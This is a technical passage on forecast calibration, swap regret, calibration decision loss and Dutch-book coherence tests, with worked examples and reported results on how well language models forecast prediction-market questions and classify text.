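Sceptic can look at the results at any time and decide whether to continue, but Shafer requires Sceptic to report the final capital, not the highest point it reached, and forbids bringing in new money after the original stake is lost. Anyone who runs several tests must also pool them. If ten bettors start with 1 each, and one finishes with 30 while the others lose everything, their pooled capital has grown from 10 to 30, so the evidence against the forecaster is a factor of 3.

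Betting can also do everything a conventional test can. Vovk and colleagues cite Jean Ville's theorem that, for any event with a probability below 1/C under the forecaster's model, Sceptic has a strategy that ends with more than C if the event happens. So for each way a forecaster can be wrong, some betting strategy profits from the error, though no single strategy profits equally from all of them.

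### Expected calibration error

Calibration corresponds to a Sceptic who looks only at the forecast, for instance one who sells whenever the forecast is 0.7 and buys whenever it is 0.3. To measure calibration, one groups the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same number. Suppose the forecaster said qᵢ on nᵢ of T occasions, and the event happened on a fraction fᵢ of those. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

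ECE = (1/T) × Σ nᵢ|qᵢ − fᵢ|.

The football forecaster has an expected calibration error of 0.2, as does a more cautious rain forecaster described by Hu and Wu (2024) in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. On half of days, this forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.4, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecast is 0.6, and it rains on 80% of them. The forecaster can tell which days are more likely to be wet but understates the difference.

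*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a technical flaw in the measure. A forecaster who always says 0.5 about events that happen half the time has a calibration error of zero. If each forecast is shifted by a different tiny amount, at most 0.001, upwards if the event is going to happen and downwards if it is not, the forecasts become slightly more accurate. But each number now occurs only once, so every group contains a single event, and the calibration error rises to about 0.5.

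Exact repeats of a forecast are rare in real data, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models on prediction markets, points out. Researchers therefore group similar forecasts into bins, for example all those between 0.6 and 0.7. The calibration error then depends partly on the choice of bins.

### Calibration and swap regret

An average gap of 0.2 does not tell the people who use the forecasts how much it will cost them. Regret does. Suppose someone trusts the forecasts, and so always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. Their external regret is how much more they would have earned per round from the best single action, taken every time. Their swap regret allows a more flexible comparison, in which they may replace each action with another wherever it occurred, such as "whenever I carried an umbrella, I should have worn a coat". If aₜ is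 the action in round t, yₜ the outcome and U the payoff, then

swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [U(σ(aₜ), yₜ) − U(aₜ, yₜ)],

where σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra linked calibration and regret in 1997. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever decision they face.

Calibration is enough, as the days with a forecast of 0.3 illustrate. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rained on exactly 30% of them, so the average payoff from any action on those days equals the expected payoff calculated from 0.3. The decision maker chose the action with the highest expected payoff, so no other action would have done better on those days. The same holds for every other forecast, so no replacement rule can raise the total payoff.

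For the converse, suppose the forecaster said 0.7 on some days and the event happened on only half of them. Suppose also that a person's action is to name a number a, and their payoff is 1 − (a − y)². This payoff is one minus the Brier score, so a person who trusts the forecast names the forecast. Replacing 0.7 with 0.5 would have raised their average payoff on those days by 0.2², or 0.04. In general, the swap regret in this problem is the average of (qᵢ − fᵢ)², which is positive unless every forecast matches its frequency.

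How much miscalibration lowers a person's payoff depends on the decision. Suppose someone who trusts the cautious forecaster bets each day on rain or dry weather, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They bet on dry weather when the forecast is 0.4 and on rain when it is 0.6, and they are right 80% of the time. Correcting the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8 would not change these bets, so the miscalibration does not lower their payoff.

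The person can now also refuse to bet and receive 0.61 for certain. A bet on dry weather seems to be worth 0.6 when the forecast is 0.4, and so does a bet on rain when the forecast is 0.6, so the person takes the sure payment every day. With the corrected forecasts they would bet every day and earn 0.8 on average, so trusting the cautious forecaster costs them 0.19 a day.

Their swap regret is still zero. They took the same action every day, so a replacement rule can only substitute one bet for all of those sure payments, and always betting on rain earns just 0.5. To recover the 0.19, they would need to respond differently to the two forecasts. They could do so if the sure payment came in two versions, one with a tiny bonus for rain and the other with a tiny bonus for dry weather. They would then pick the dry version when the forecast is 0.4 and the rain version when it is 0.6, and replacing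 each with the matching bet would gain nearly 0.19. Foster and Vohra's result therefore needs to cover every possible decision, because a fault in the forecasts may produce no swap regret in a particular one.

### U-calibration and calibration decision loss

A forecaster often does not know who will use the forecasts or for what. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a good Brier score does not protect every user. In their example, 50 of 100 events happen. The forecaster always says 0 or 1, and is right about 40 of the events that happen and 40 of those that don't. The average Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. But suppose a user must bet on or against each event at odds of 9 to 1. A bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Following the forecasts earns 30 in total, while betting on every event earns 40. The forecasts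 do worse because the user loses 0.9 on each of the ten events that the forecaster wrongly ruled out. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded scoring rule avoids this problem.

They propose U-calibration error instead, the largest external regret any user could have across all decisions with payoffs in a fixed range. They show that it is at most a small multiple of the expected calibration error, so calibrated forecasts keep every user's external regret at or below zero. But forecasts can have zero U-calibration error without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 0.75 before every wet day and 0.25 before every dry one, with equal numbers of each. The U-calibration error is zero because trusting these forecasts is never worse than the best single action. Yet a user who can either take a sure payment of 0.76 or bet on the weather to win 1 would take the sure payment every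 day, because the forecasts give the better bet an expected payoff of only 0.75. Betting on the weather the forecaster thought more likely would have won 1 every day.

Hu and Wu use the more demanding comparison. Their calibration decision loss is the most any user could have gained per round by correcting every forecast to its observed frequency, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it equals the largest swap regret over all such decisions. The calibration decision loss is 0.2 for the cautious forecaster, and the loss in the betting example approaches this value as the sure payment falls towards 0.6. For the forecaster who says 0.25 and 0.75, the calibration decision loss is 0.25.

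The calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the expected calibration error (ECE) and twice the ECE, and it can be close to the lower end. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts using 100 evenly spaced values, and each value is 0.01 too high. The ECE is 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is at most 0.0008. Someone choosing between two actions switches at one particular probability, so an error of 0.01 matters to them only when the forecast is within 0.01 of that probability. The ECE includes all 10,000 errors in full, although only a small fraction of them affect any one user.

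### How fast a forecaster can become calibrated

These measures also differ in how small a forecaster can make them when an adversary controls the weather. A forecaster who follows a deterministic rule cannot become calibrated. The adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can make the calibration error shrink towards zero by drawing each forecast at random from a suitable distribution. This works even if the adversary knows the distribution, as long as it chooses the weather without knowing the draw.

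The table gives the rates after T rounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Measure | What a forecaster can guarantee | What no forecaster can beat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | slightly better than T^(−1/3) | T^(−0.472) |
| U-calibration error | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |
| Calibration decision loss | T^(−1/2) × log T | T^(−1/2) |

Forecasters can thus protect every user faster than they can become calibrated in the usual sense. This is possible because, as Roth and Shi (2024) explain in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, a user has no swap regret if, for each action, the forecasts are right on average over the days on which the user takes it. Calibration requires more than this. Their bound on swap regret still grew with the number of actions available to the user, and Hu and Wu removed this dependence. The practical gain is smaller than the exponents suggest,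 because with equal constants T^(−1/2) × log T falls below T^(−1/3) only after more than 20 million rounds.

### Estimating the loss from a sample

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that the calibration decision loss is unusable for grading a real forecaster, because only a limited sample of forecasts and outcomes is available. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so no two are the same. In the number-naming problem, a rule chosen in hindsight can then replace each forecast with the 0 or 1 that followed it. Every forecast was at least 1/3 away from the outcome, so the apparent regret is at least 1/9 in a sample of any size, even though the forecaster's real loss is zero.

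The difficulty is general. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can have both of these properties:

- It is an upper limit on the swap regret of everyone who acts on the exact forecasts.
- It shrinks to zero on larger and larger samples from a calibrated forecaster.

Earlier researchers responded by restricting the replacement rules. One measure, the cutoff calibration error, considers only rules that keep the forecasts in the same order, such as raising all of them. It is easy to estimate but can miss other kinds of error. Bairaktari and colleagues instead have the user first round each forecast to a grid, choosing at random between the two nearest points so that the average is unchanged. On a grid of quarters, 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. Many forecasts now share each grid point, so a sample shows how often the event follows each one.

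A fine grid keeps the rounding error small but leaves few forecasts at each point. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, is therefore calculated over grids of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Each grid's value is the larger of its spacing and its estimated loss, and the measure is the smallest of these values. If the measure is α, anyone who rounds forecasts to the grid that gave this value has a swap regret of at most 4α in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. With a sample of size T, the error in estimating the measure is at most about T^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the best earlier measure with a guarantee for all replacement rules, a binned version of the expected calibration error, the error shrinks only as T^(−1/3).

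For the cautious forecaster, the new measure equals 1/16, so swap regret is guaranteed not to exceed 0.25. This limit is loose and does not cover users who do not round. Still, an auditor can compute the new measure from an ordinary record of forecasts, unlike the measure it replaces.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration, even measured perfectly, leaves out much of what makes a forecaster useful. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on half the days is calibrated, unlike the cautious forecaster, but the cautious forecaster's predictions are more useful to anyone betting on the weather.

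In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the Brier score into parts that make the difference visible:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (qᵢ − fᵢ)², so a lower number is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between the frequencies fᵢ and the overall frequency, and it is high when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and is 0.25 when that frequency is one half. The person who always says 0.5 scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The cautious forecaster scores 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20, and would score 0.16 after correction. Calibration alone would rank the person who always says 0.5 above the cautious forecaster, whose forecasts are more useful.

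Forecasters can also pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events. Vovk and colleagues show that Forecaster can stop Sceptic from gaining anything if Sceptic must announce each bet in advance as a continuous function of the forecast. A logical inductor sets its prices against continuous traders in much the same way. If Sceptic checks only whether the total of the forecasts matches the number of events, the resulting forecasts are absurd, with Forecaster saying 1 whenever the number of events so far is above the total of the forecasts and 0 whenever it is below. The two totals never differ by more than 1, even though the forecasts carry no information about the next event.

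A forecaster can pass such tests and still lose to a bettor who uses information beyond the forecast. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to the home side in 50 football matches and to the favourite in 50 tennis matches. The home side wins 25 times and the favourite 45 times. Together they win exactly 70% of the matches, so the calibration error is zero. But a bettor, called Sceptic, who bets as if the probabilities were 0.5 for football and 0.9 for tennis multiplies the starting capital by about 26,000. Vovk and colleagues therefore let Sceptic use any information available before the forecast. The test is harder to pass when the bettor can use more information, and a forecaster's score depends on which events the tester chooses and how the tester groups them.

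All of these tests also need outcomes, often hundreds of them. They cannot score a probability for an event in 2100 until the score is too late to be useful, and a forecaster's record on football is weak evidence of how good their forecast for 2100 is.

### Language models on real forecasting questions

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, were given only the question and could not search for information. On the questions settled after mid-2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated by construction, would have scored 0.216. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, did worse, at 0.234. The Claude models may have done better partly from memory, since three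 of them have listed training cutoffs after June 2025.

The subject of the questions mattered more than the version of Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on 34 questions about geopolitics and 0.205 on 243 about sport, where lower scores are better. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitical questions. The geopolitical scores are unreliable because there were only 34 questions, but someone who tested only geopolitics would have concluded that the newer model was much worse.

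*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) measured calibration directly by comparing the probabilities a leading model gave for resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis with its later success. The probabilities averaged 0.617 over 87 conjectures, which implies about 54 successes, but the model solved only 9.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share solved |
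|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

With these bands as bins, the expected calibration error is about 0.51. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving every conjecture a probability of 0.5. But its ranking of the conjectures was useful, since it gave a randomly chosen solved conjecture a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Like the cautious forecaster, the model had useful information but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, although its error was overconfidence. All the conjectures came from one field, so a single misjudgement of that field's difficulty could explain much of the calibration error.

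Overconfidence is common in other tests too, but not on every kind of question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about science, but all six models tested were overconfident on yes-or-no questions and on predicting dates. Some models also favoured one answer. GPT-4o leaned towards "no", and was right on 19% of the yes-or-no questions in their original form and 77% of altered versions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five leading models were miscalibrated on prediction-market questions even though their instructions told them to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

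*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that applying a standard statistical recalibration after the fact slightly improved bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions, lowering their Brier scores by 0.016 on average.

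## What incoherence can and cannot show about calibration

Checking calibration requires outcomes, often many of them. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, calculates that the most cited calibration result in deep learning, an error of 0.012 on a standard set of labelled images, is smaller than the statistical noise in the estimate. Guaranteed loss can be calculated without outcomes, but in general a large loss does not imply poor calibration, nor does a small one imply good calibration. Kato shows that incoherent answers do sometimes prove a forecaster miscalibrated, and works out the most that can be proved this way.

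### Calibrated but incoherent, coherent but wrong

Suppose a forecaster always knows whether it will rain. The forecaster gives rain a probability of 1 before every wet day and 0 before every dry one, but always answers 0.5 when asked whether it will stay dry. If half the days are dry, the answers to each question are perfectly calibrated. Yet the two answers add up to 1.5 before every wet day and 0.5 before every dry one. Suppose the forecaster will trade at these prices a contract on each outcome that pays 1 if the outcome happens. A bettor is then sure to gain 0.5 a day by selling both contracts when the prices add up to 1.5 and buying both when they add up to 0.5.

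This is one of Kato's two counterexamples, put in terms of the weather. In the other, a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7 on half the days, and the reverse on the rest. It rains half the time under either forecast. No bettor can guarantee a profit, but the calibration error is 0.2 for both rain and dry weather. A language model can also be coherent but useless. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that this happens when the model never commits to a claim or to its negation.

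### Why calibration implies coherence only on average

If a forecaster is calibrated on a question, their average answer equals the frequency of the event. A calibrated forecaster who says 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the others will see rain on half of all days. The frequencies of different events are coherent because they all come from the same record. For example, the frequencies of wet and dry days add up to 1. The average answers of a forecaster who is calibrated on every question must therefore be coherent too, although the answers on any given day need not be. The confused forecaster's average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.

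A forecaster whose average answers are incoherent is miscalibrated on at least one question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the incoherence of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 1.14 on average. The frequencies of the three labels must add up to 1, so Jev's errors on the three questions total at least 0.14, which proves that it is miscalibrated.

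The same researchers found that the sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. That figure alone proves nothing about calibration, because it treats sums above and below 1 alike, and the confused forecaster's sums are off by 0.5 every day. Jev's makers called it calibrated and also advised users not to expect separate answers to satisfy arithmetic identities, and Kato notes that these two statements need not conflict.

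### The theorem

A bettor can use patterns in the answers as evidence, as well as averages. Kato's central theorem gives the exact amount of miscalibration these patterns can reveal.

Give each question j a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the calibration error be the weighted average of the errors on the separate questions. On each occasion, with stated probabilities pⱼ and truth values vⱼ as before, the bettor chooses a stake sⱼ between −1 and 1 for each question. The bettor never learns the outcomes, so each occasion counts as if the worst possible world for the bettor had come true. If the answers take only finitely many values, then

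least possible calibration error = max over permitted stakes of the average of [ min over worlds of Σ wⱼsⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ) ].

The left-hand side is the forecaster's smallest error across all logically possible records of outcomes. The average on the right runs over the occasions.

Whatever happened, the calibration error is at least the bettor's worst-case average profit, the figure on the right. The real outcomes cannot be worse for the bettor than the worst ones, so the bettor's real average profit is at least that figure. A bettor whose stakes never exceed 1 also cannot earn more than the gaps between the answers and the frequencies. The converse follows from the duality of linear programs, as in the proof that guaranteed loss equals a distance. If no permitted bet is guaranteed to earn more than a given amount, some possible record of outcomes brings the calibration error down to that amount.

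What counts as a permitted stake decides which kind of calibration the bettor tests:

- If the stake on each question is the same every day, the bettor tests only whether the average answer matches the frequency.
- If the stake on a question may depend on the answer to that question, the bettor tests calibration in the usual sense.
- If the stake may depend on all the answers given that day, the bettor tests joint calibration, which compares each answer with the frequency on days when the forecaster gave that whole set of answers.

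A bettor who sees all the forecaster's answers can choose the best Dutch book each day. When each stake has its own limit, the average guaranteed loss is therefore a lower bound on the joint calibration error. It is not always a lower bound on the ordinary calibration error, which is why the confused forecaster can lose money every day and still be calibrated on each question.

### A worked example

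Kato uses four equally common pairs of answers to separate the three tests. Each question has a weight of 1/2, so a sure gain of 1/2 from one contract of each kind counts as 1/4.

| Rain | Dry | Sum | Worst-case profit if each stake depends on its own answer | Worst-case profit if stakes depend on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
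| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | | | 1/16 | 3/16 |

The average answers are 1/2 and 1/2, which are coherent, so a bettor with constant stakes gains nothing.

A bettor who sees both answers buys both contracts when the answers sum to less than 1 and sells both when they sum to more. If each stake may depend only on its own answer, this plan fails in the first two rows, because the bettor would have to buy the dry contract at 1/2 in one row and sell it at the same price in the other. The bettor's best plan is then to buy the rain contract at 0 and sell it at 1, and to leave the dry contract alone at 1/2, buy it at 3/4 and sell it at 1/4. In the worst case, these bets earn nothing in the first two rows and 1/8 in each of the others.

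No other bet could prove a calibration error larger than 1/16, because one possible record of outcomes gives exactly that error. Suppose it rains when, and only when, the rain answer is 1. The rain answers are then perfect, and the dry answer of 1/2 is also right, since half of the days with that answer are dry. The dry answers of 3/4 and 1/4 are each off by 1/4. Together they make up half of the dry answers, so the error is 1/8 on that question and 1/16 averaged over both questions. The average distance to coherence is 3/16, so an auditor who reported it as the calibration error would be claiming three times as much error as the answers can prove.

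The theorem uses only the answers and their logical connections, so it can miss errors that are plain to anyone who knows the subject. In another of Kato's examples, a forecaster asked to divide probability among the faces of a fair die picks a face at random and gives it 0.83. The same forecaster says 1/6 when asked about each face separately. The first set of answers is wildly overconfident, but a bettor whose stakes depend only on the answer to each question cannot prove an error, because it is logically possible for the die to land on the chosen face 83% of the time.

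### Which answer is wrong?

Proof that a set of answers is miscalibrated does not show which question's answers are at fault. If someone's probabilities for "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1.19 on average, the "rain" answers may be perfectly calibrated and the "no rain" answers too high, or the other way round. Kato proves that asking more questions never helps to show that the answers to one question, chosen in advance, are miscalibrated if the auditor assumes nothing about the accuracy of the answers to the other questions. A calibration error of at least 0.05 for the whole set implies only that some question has an error of at least 0.05.

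Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 every day and another gives it 0.4. They cannot both be calibrated, and an outsider can make a sure gain of 0.3 a day by buying a bet on rain from the second and selling it to the first. The outsider could not make a sure gain from either forecaster alone. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) proves that a sure gain from trading with both is available exactly when no possible outcomes would make both forecasters calibrated.

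Wang proves that self-evaluation without outcomes gives no information about calibration, and Kato reaches a similar conclusion for questions with no logical connection. Whatever probabilities the forecaster states, the true chance of each event might be exactly the stated one. Only logical connections between events, or events that are certain or impossible, can rule this out.

### Rounding and smoother stakes

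The exact bound on ordinary calibration error has a defect, which is that tiny changes in the forecasts can change it greatly. If the confused forecaster answers "will it stay dry?" with 0.499 before dry days and 0.501 before wet ones, instead of always saying 0.5, the bound jumps from 0 to 0.2505. Rounding the answers to two decimal places brings it back to 0.

The jump occurs because the bettor, who previously had to place the same stake on every answer of 0.5, can now tell from the third decimal place which days to buy and which to sell. Expected calibration error has a similar weakness when outcomes are known, as the tiny shifts in Kleinberg and colleagues' example showed.

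Kato's remedy is to let the bettor's stake change by at most H times the change in the forecaster's answer, for some chosen number H. With H = 5, the stakes on 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.01 instead of 2, and the bound falls to about 0.00125. If the forecaster had said 0.4 and 0.6, the exact bound would be 0.3 and the smooth one 0.15. Changing the answers changes the smooth bound by at most (1 + H) times the average change, so rounding them to two decimal places can hardly affect it.

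The drawback of this stability is that no stable bound is guaranteed to stay above a fixed fraction of the exact one, since the exact bound can jump to 0.25 after an arbitrarily small change. But for any H above zero, the smooth bound is positive whenever the exact one is, so smoothing never makes a provable error unprovable. It can make the error look much smaller, and an auditor may then need far more data to detect it.

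### Four predictors tested without outcomes

Kato then applied the method to four real systems, registering the plan before collecting the data. The systems were Jev; Eikos-4B, an open-weight model of the same type as Jev; Qwen3.5-4B, the language model on which Eikos is based; and DeBERTa, a classifier that judges whether a text supports a statement. They answered questions about news articles on four topics (the AG News data set) and encyclopedia entries on fourteen subjects (DBpedia-14). For each article, a system divided probability among the four topics, then separately gave the probability that the topic was, for instance, sports, and the probability that it was not sports. For the encyclopedia entries, the systems also answered questions about groups of subjects, such as "an animal or a plant".

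The bettor learned from earlier items which stakes paid off and fixed each stake before seeing the next item. To test whether the smooth bound was above some value, a second layer of betting staked capital on the worst-case profits exceeding that value. If the bound was no higher than that value, the capital had at most a 1 in 140 chance of ever growing 140-fold, by Ville's inequality. The certificate is the highest value that the capital's growth ruled out. The chance that any of the seven certificates was too high was at most 5%.

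A pilot on 200 items from each data set was used to choose which systems went forward. Jev did not go forward on the encyclopedia entries because its certificate was 0 and a rough estimate of the bound, 0.0128, fell just short of the required 0.013. The other seven combinations of system and data set all produced positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194. The first came after 170 items and the last after 1,580. Kato also estimated the calibration errors from the true labels.

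| System | News: certificate | News: estimate from labels | Encyclopedia: certificate | Encyclopedia: estimate from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | 0.059 | not collected | not collected |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Eikos | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.215 |

The certificates recovered between about half and nine tenths of the estimated error without using any labels. They also ranked the systems in the same order as the labels did on both data sets. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because a system with a low certified minimum can still have a large error.

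For these systems, an auditor could have found nearly all of the provable error by checking whether the average answers added up. A bettor with constant stakes, who can detect only incoherent averages, did slightly better than the more flexible bettor in five of the seven cases and clearly worse in only one (DeBERTa on news, 0.061 against 0.070). The flexible bettor can in principle prove at least as much error, but has more to learn from the same data.

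### What a certificate of zero means

A certificate of zero means that calibration has not been refuted. Every forecaster whose answers are always coherent gets a zero, however bad its forecasts are, so Jev's zero in the pilot is no evidence that it was calibrated on encyclopedia entries.

An auditor also cannot use a certificate to detect that a forecaster has got worse when only the world has changed. In one simulation, Kato kept the pattern of answers fixed and changed how the outcomes depended on them. The true calibration error went from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45, while the smooth bound stayed at 0.24.

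A positive certificate is valid only if the logical connections it assumes actually hold. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the home side a 0.4 chance of winning and the away side 0.2. An auditor who forgets that matches can be drawn will expect these to add up to 1, and will certify an error of 0.2 where there is none. An auditor who doubts that a connection holds can safely leave it out, since doing so cannot raise the bound.

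Removing incoherence can make calibration worse. Suppose one of three teams must win a league, and a forecaster always gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 when their real chances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It lowers the total squared gap from the real chances from 0.17 to 0.14, as expected from the dominance theorem. But the absolute gaps, which make up the calibration error here, rise in total from 0.5 to 0.6. The bound falls from 0.1 to 0, so an auditor who watched only the bound would see an improvement.

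### CoherenceBench

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, have the opposite worry, that researchers who check only calibration will overlook incoherence. They compared three ways of measuring a language model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. The first is to ask the model for a probability. The second is to ask it whether the answer is true and record the probability it gives to the word "True". The third is to collect 16 answers to the same question and calculate the share that agree.

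One test in Matta and colleagues' CoherenceBench uses two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They reason that naming the director in the prompt makes the question easier, so a model's confidence should not fall. But for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, confidence measured by agreement fell on 31% of the questions.

Some of those failures may not be incoherence. Someone who is 90% sure that Smith directed the film, and knows that Smith was born in Paris, can coherently be 90% sure that the director was born in Paris. If they then learn that the director was Jones, whose birthplace they don't know, they should become less confident. Each share also comes from only 16 answers, so some will fall by chance.

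The results hardly support the abstract's description of the measures as "appearing well-calibrated". The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.251 for agreement and 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two measures. Stated probabilities broke the two-step rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because they were nearly always close to 1. For the same reason, the sum of the probabilities that the model stated for its different answers to one question differed from 1 by about 5 on average, which is a failure even if the two-step test is in doubt. Only Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had a perfect calibration score, and it apparently gave its answers a probability of 0 and got none of them right.

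The experiments by Matta and colleagues suggest that calibration and coherence can improve together or separately, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the two are unrelated. Under the product rule, one test of coherence, a model's confidence in a two-step answer should equal its confidence in the first step times its confidence in the second. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average violation of the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144. But a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human preferences was slightly better calibrated than the original and 15% worse on the product rule.

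### Incoherence as a warning sign

Incoherence may be more useful for deciding which answers to check than for grading a forecaster's calibration. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared language models' direct probabilities for statements with the probabilities implied by their answers about intermediate possibilities, much as one might check a forecast that a train will be late against forecasts for snowy and clear days. Within every model, answers with a large mismatch had two to five times the error of coherent ones. An auditor who can look up only some of the outcomes could start with the mismatches. But when the direct and implied probabilities disagree, which is more reliable depends on the model, so the auditor still needs outcomes to tell which to trust.

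## How guaranteed loss is measured in language models

To measure a language model's guaranteed loss, a researcher asks the model for the probabilities of logically related events and then calculates the best Dutch book against its answers. The result depends on which events the researcher chooses, how they ask about them, and the limit on the bets.

### The procedure step by step

Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. They split the possible returns into four outcomes, exactly one of which will occur: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. An event is any group of these outcomes, such as "between −1 and 1". There are 14 events, leaving out the empty group and the group of all four.

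Anyone can repeat the measurement in five steps:

1. Divide what could happen into outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case, and define each event as a group of outcomes.
2. Make a table M with a row for each event and a column for each outcome. Enter 1 where the outcome makes the event true and 0 elsewhere.
3. Ask the model for the probability of each event, using a new conversation for each question but the same background information and instructions.
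4. Use a linear program to find the stakes with the highest guaranteed profit.
5. Repeat this for many cases, here many stocks and dates, and average the profits.

For step 4, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, uᵢ the number of contracts the bettor buys on it and wᵢ the number the bettor sells. The program chooses the stakes and the guaranteed profit G to

maximise G, subject to

Σᵢ (uᵢ − wᵢ)(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ G for every outcome j, and

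Σᵢ (uᵢ + wᵢ) ≤ 1, with no uᵢ or wᵢ below zero.

By the duality proof given earlier, G is also the distance from the answers to the coherent set.

In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The bettor buys a third of a contract on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 0.0111. Raising each narrow-range probability by that same amount and lowering the wide-range probability by it would make the set coherent.

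Andrews points out that answers that pass this test cannot fail any other coherence test applied to them. Passing a list of separate rules doesn't guarantee this. For example, the forecaster who gave 0.9 to each of the three claims about voters disagreeing would pass every rule about pairs of claims, but the linear program would find the contradiction.

### What the researcher's choices change

When events are built from ranges of a number, their logical relations are certain. A researcher can also start from a real question and write related ones. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) does this with questions such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and whether they will win by at least 5%. Such questions are closer to what people ask, but a careless definition can break the logical link between them, and the program will then report a guaranteed loss that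 doesn't exist.

The number of decimal places in the answers limits how small a loss the test can detect. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four, so rounding changed each answer by at most 0.00005. Since guaranteed loss is a distance, rounding a coherent set of answers could not create a loss larger than that. If they had asked for whole percentages, rounding could have created a loss of up to 0.005, more than twice the average they measured for their most coherent model.

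Random variation between runs can produce a guaranteed loss even when a model's average answers are coherent. Suppose a model answers 0.55 or 0.65 for rain, each half the time, and 0.35 or 0.45 for no rain. The two answers add up to 0.90 a quarter of the time, 1.10 a quarter of the time and 1.00 otherwise, so the average guaranteed loss is 0.025. But the average answers are 0.60 and 0.40, which are coherent. Averaging the answers before looking for a Dutch book therefore removes losses caused by noise and leaves those caused by a stable contradiction. This never raises the loss, because guaranteed loss is a convex function of the answers. Averaging the losses instead gives a better measure of what a user faces, since most users ask only once.

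Step 3 also leaves some decisions open. Andrews advises giving the model one role for the whole batch, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. He would count it as a violation if rewording a question changed the answer. Dragonevskiy calculates the probability from how likely the model is to answer "yes", rather than asking for a number. Andrews and Sarkar used separate conversations to imitate questions from different users. They retried whenever a reply was missing or malformed, which happened with about 1% of requests to their main model, mostly because of the provider's limits and errors.

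### The first consistency checks

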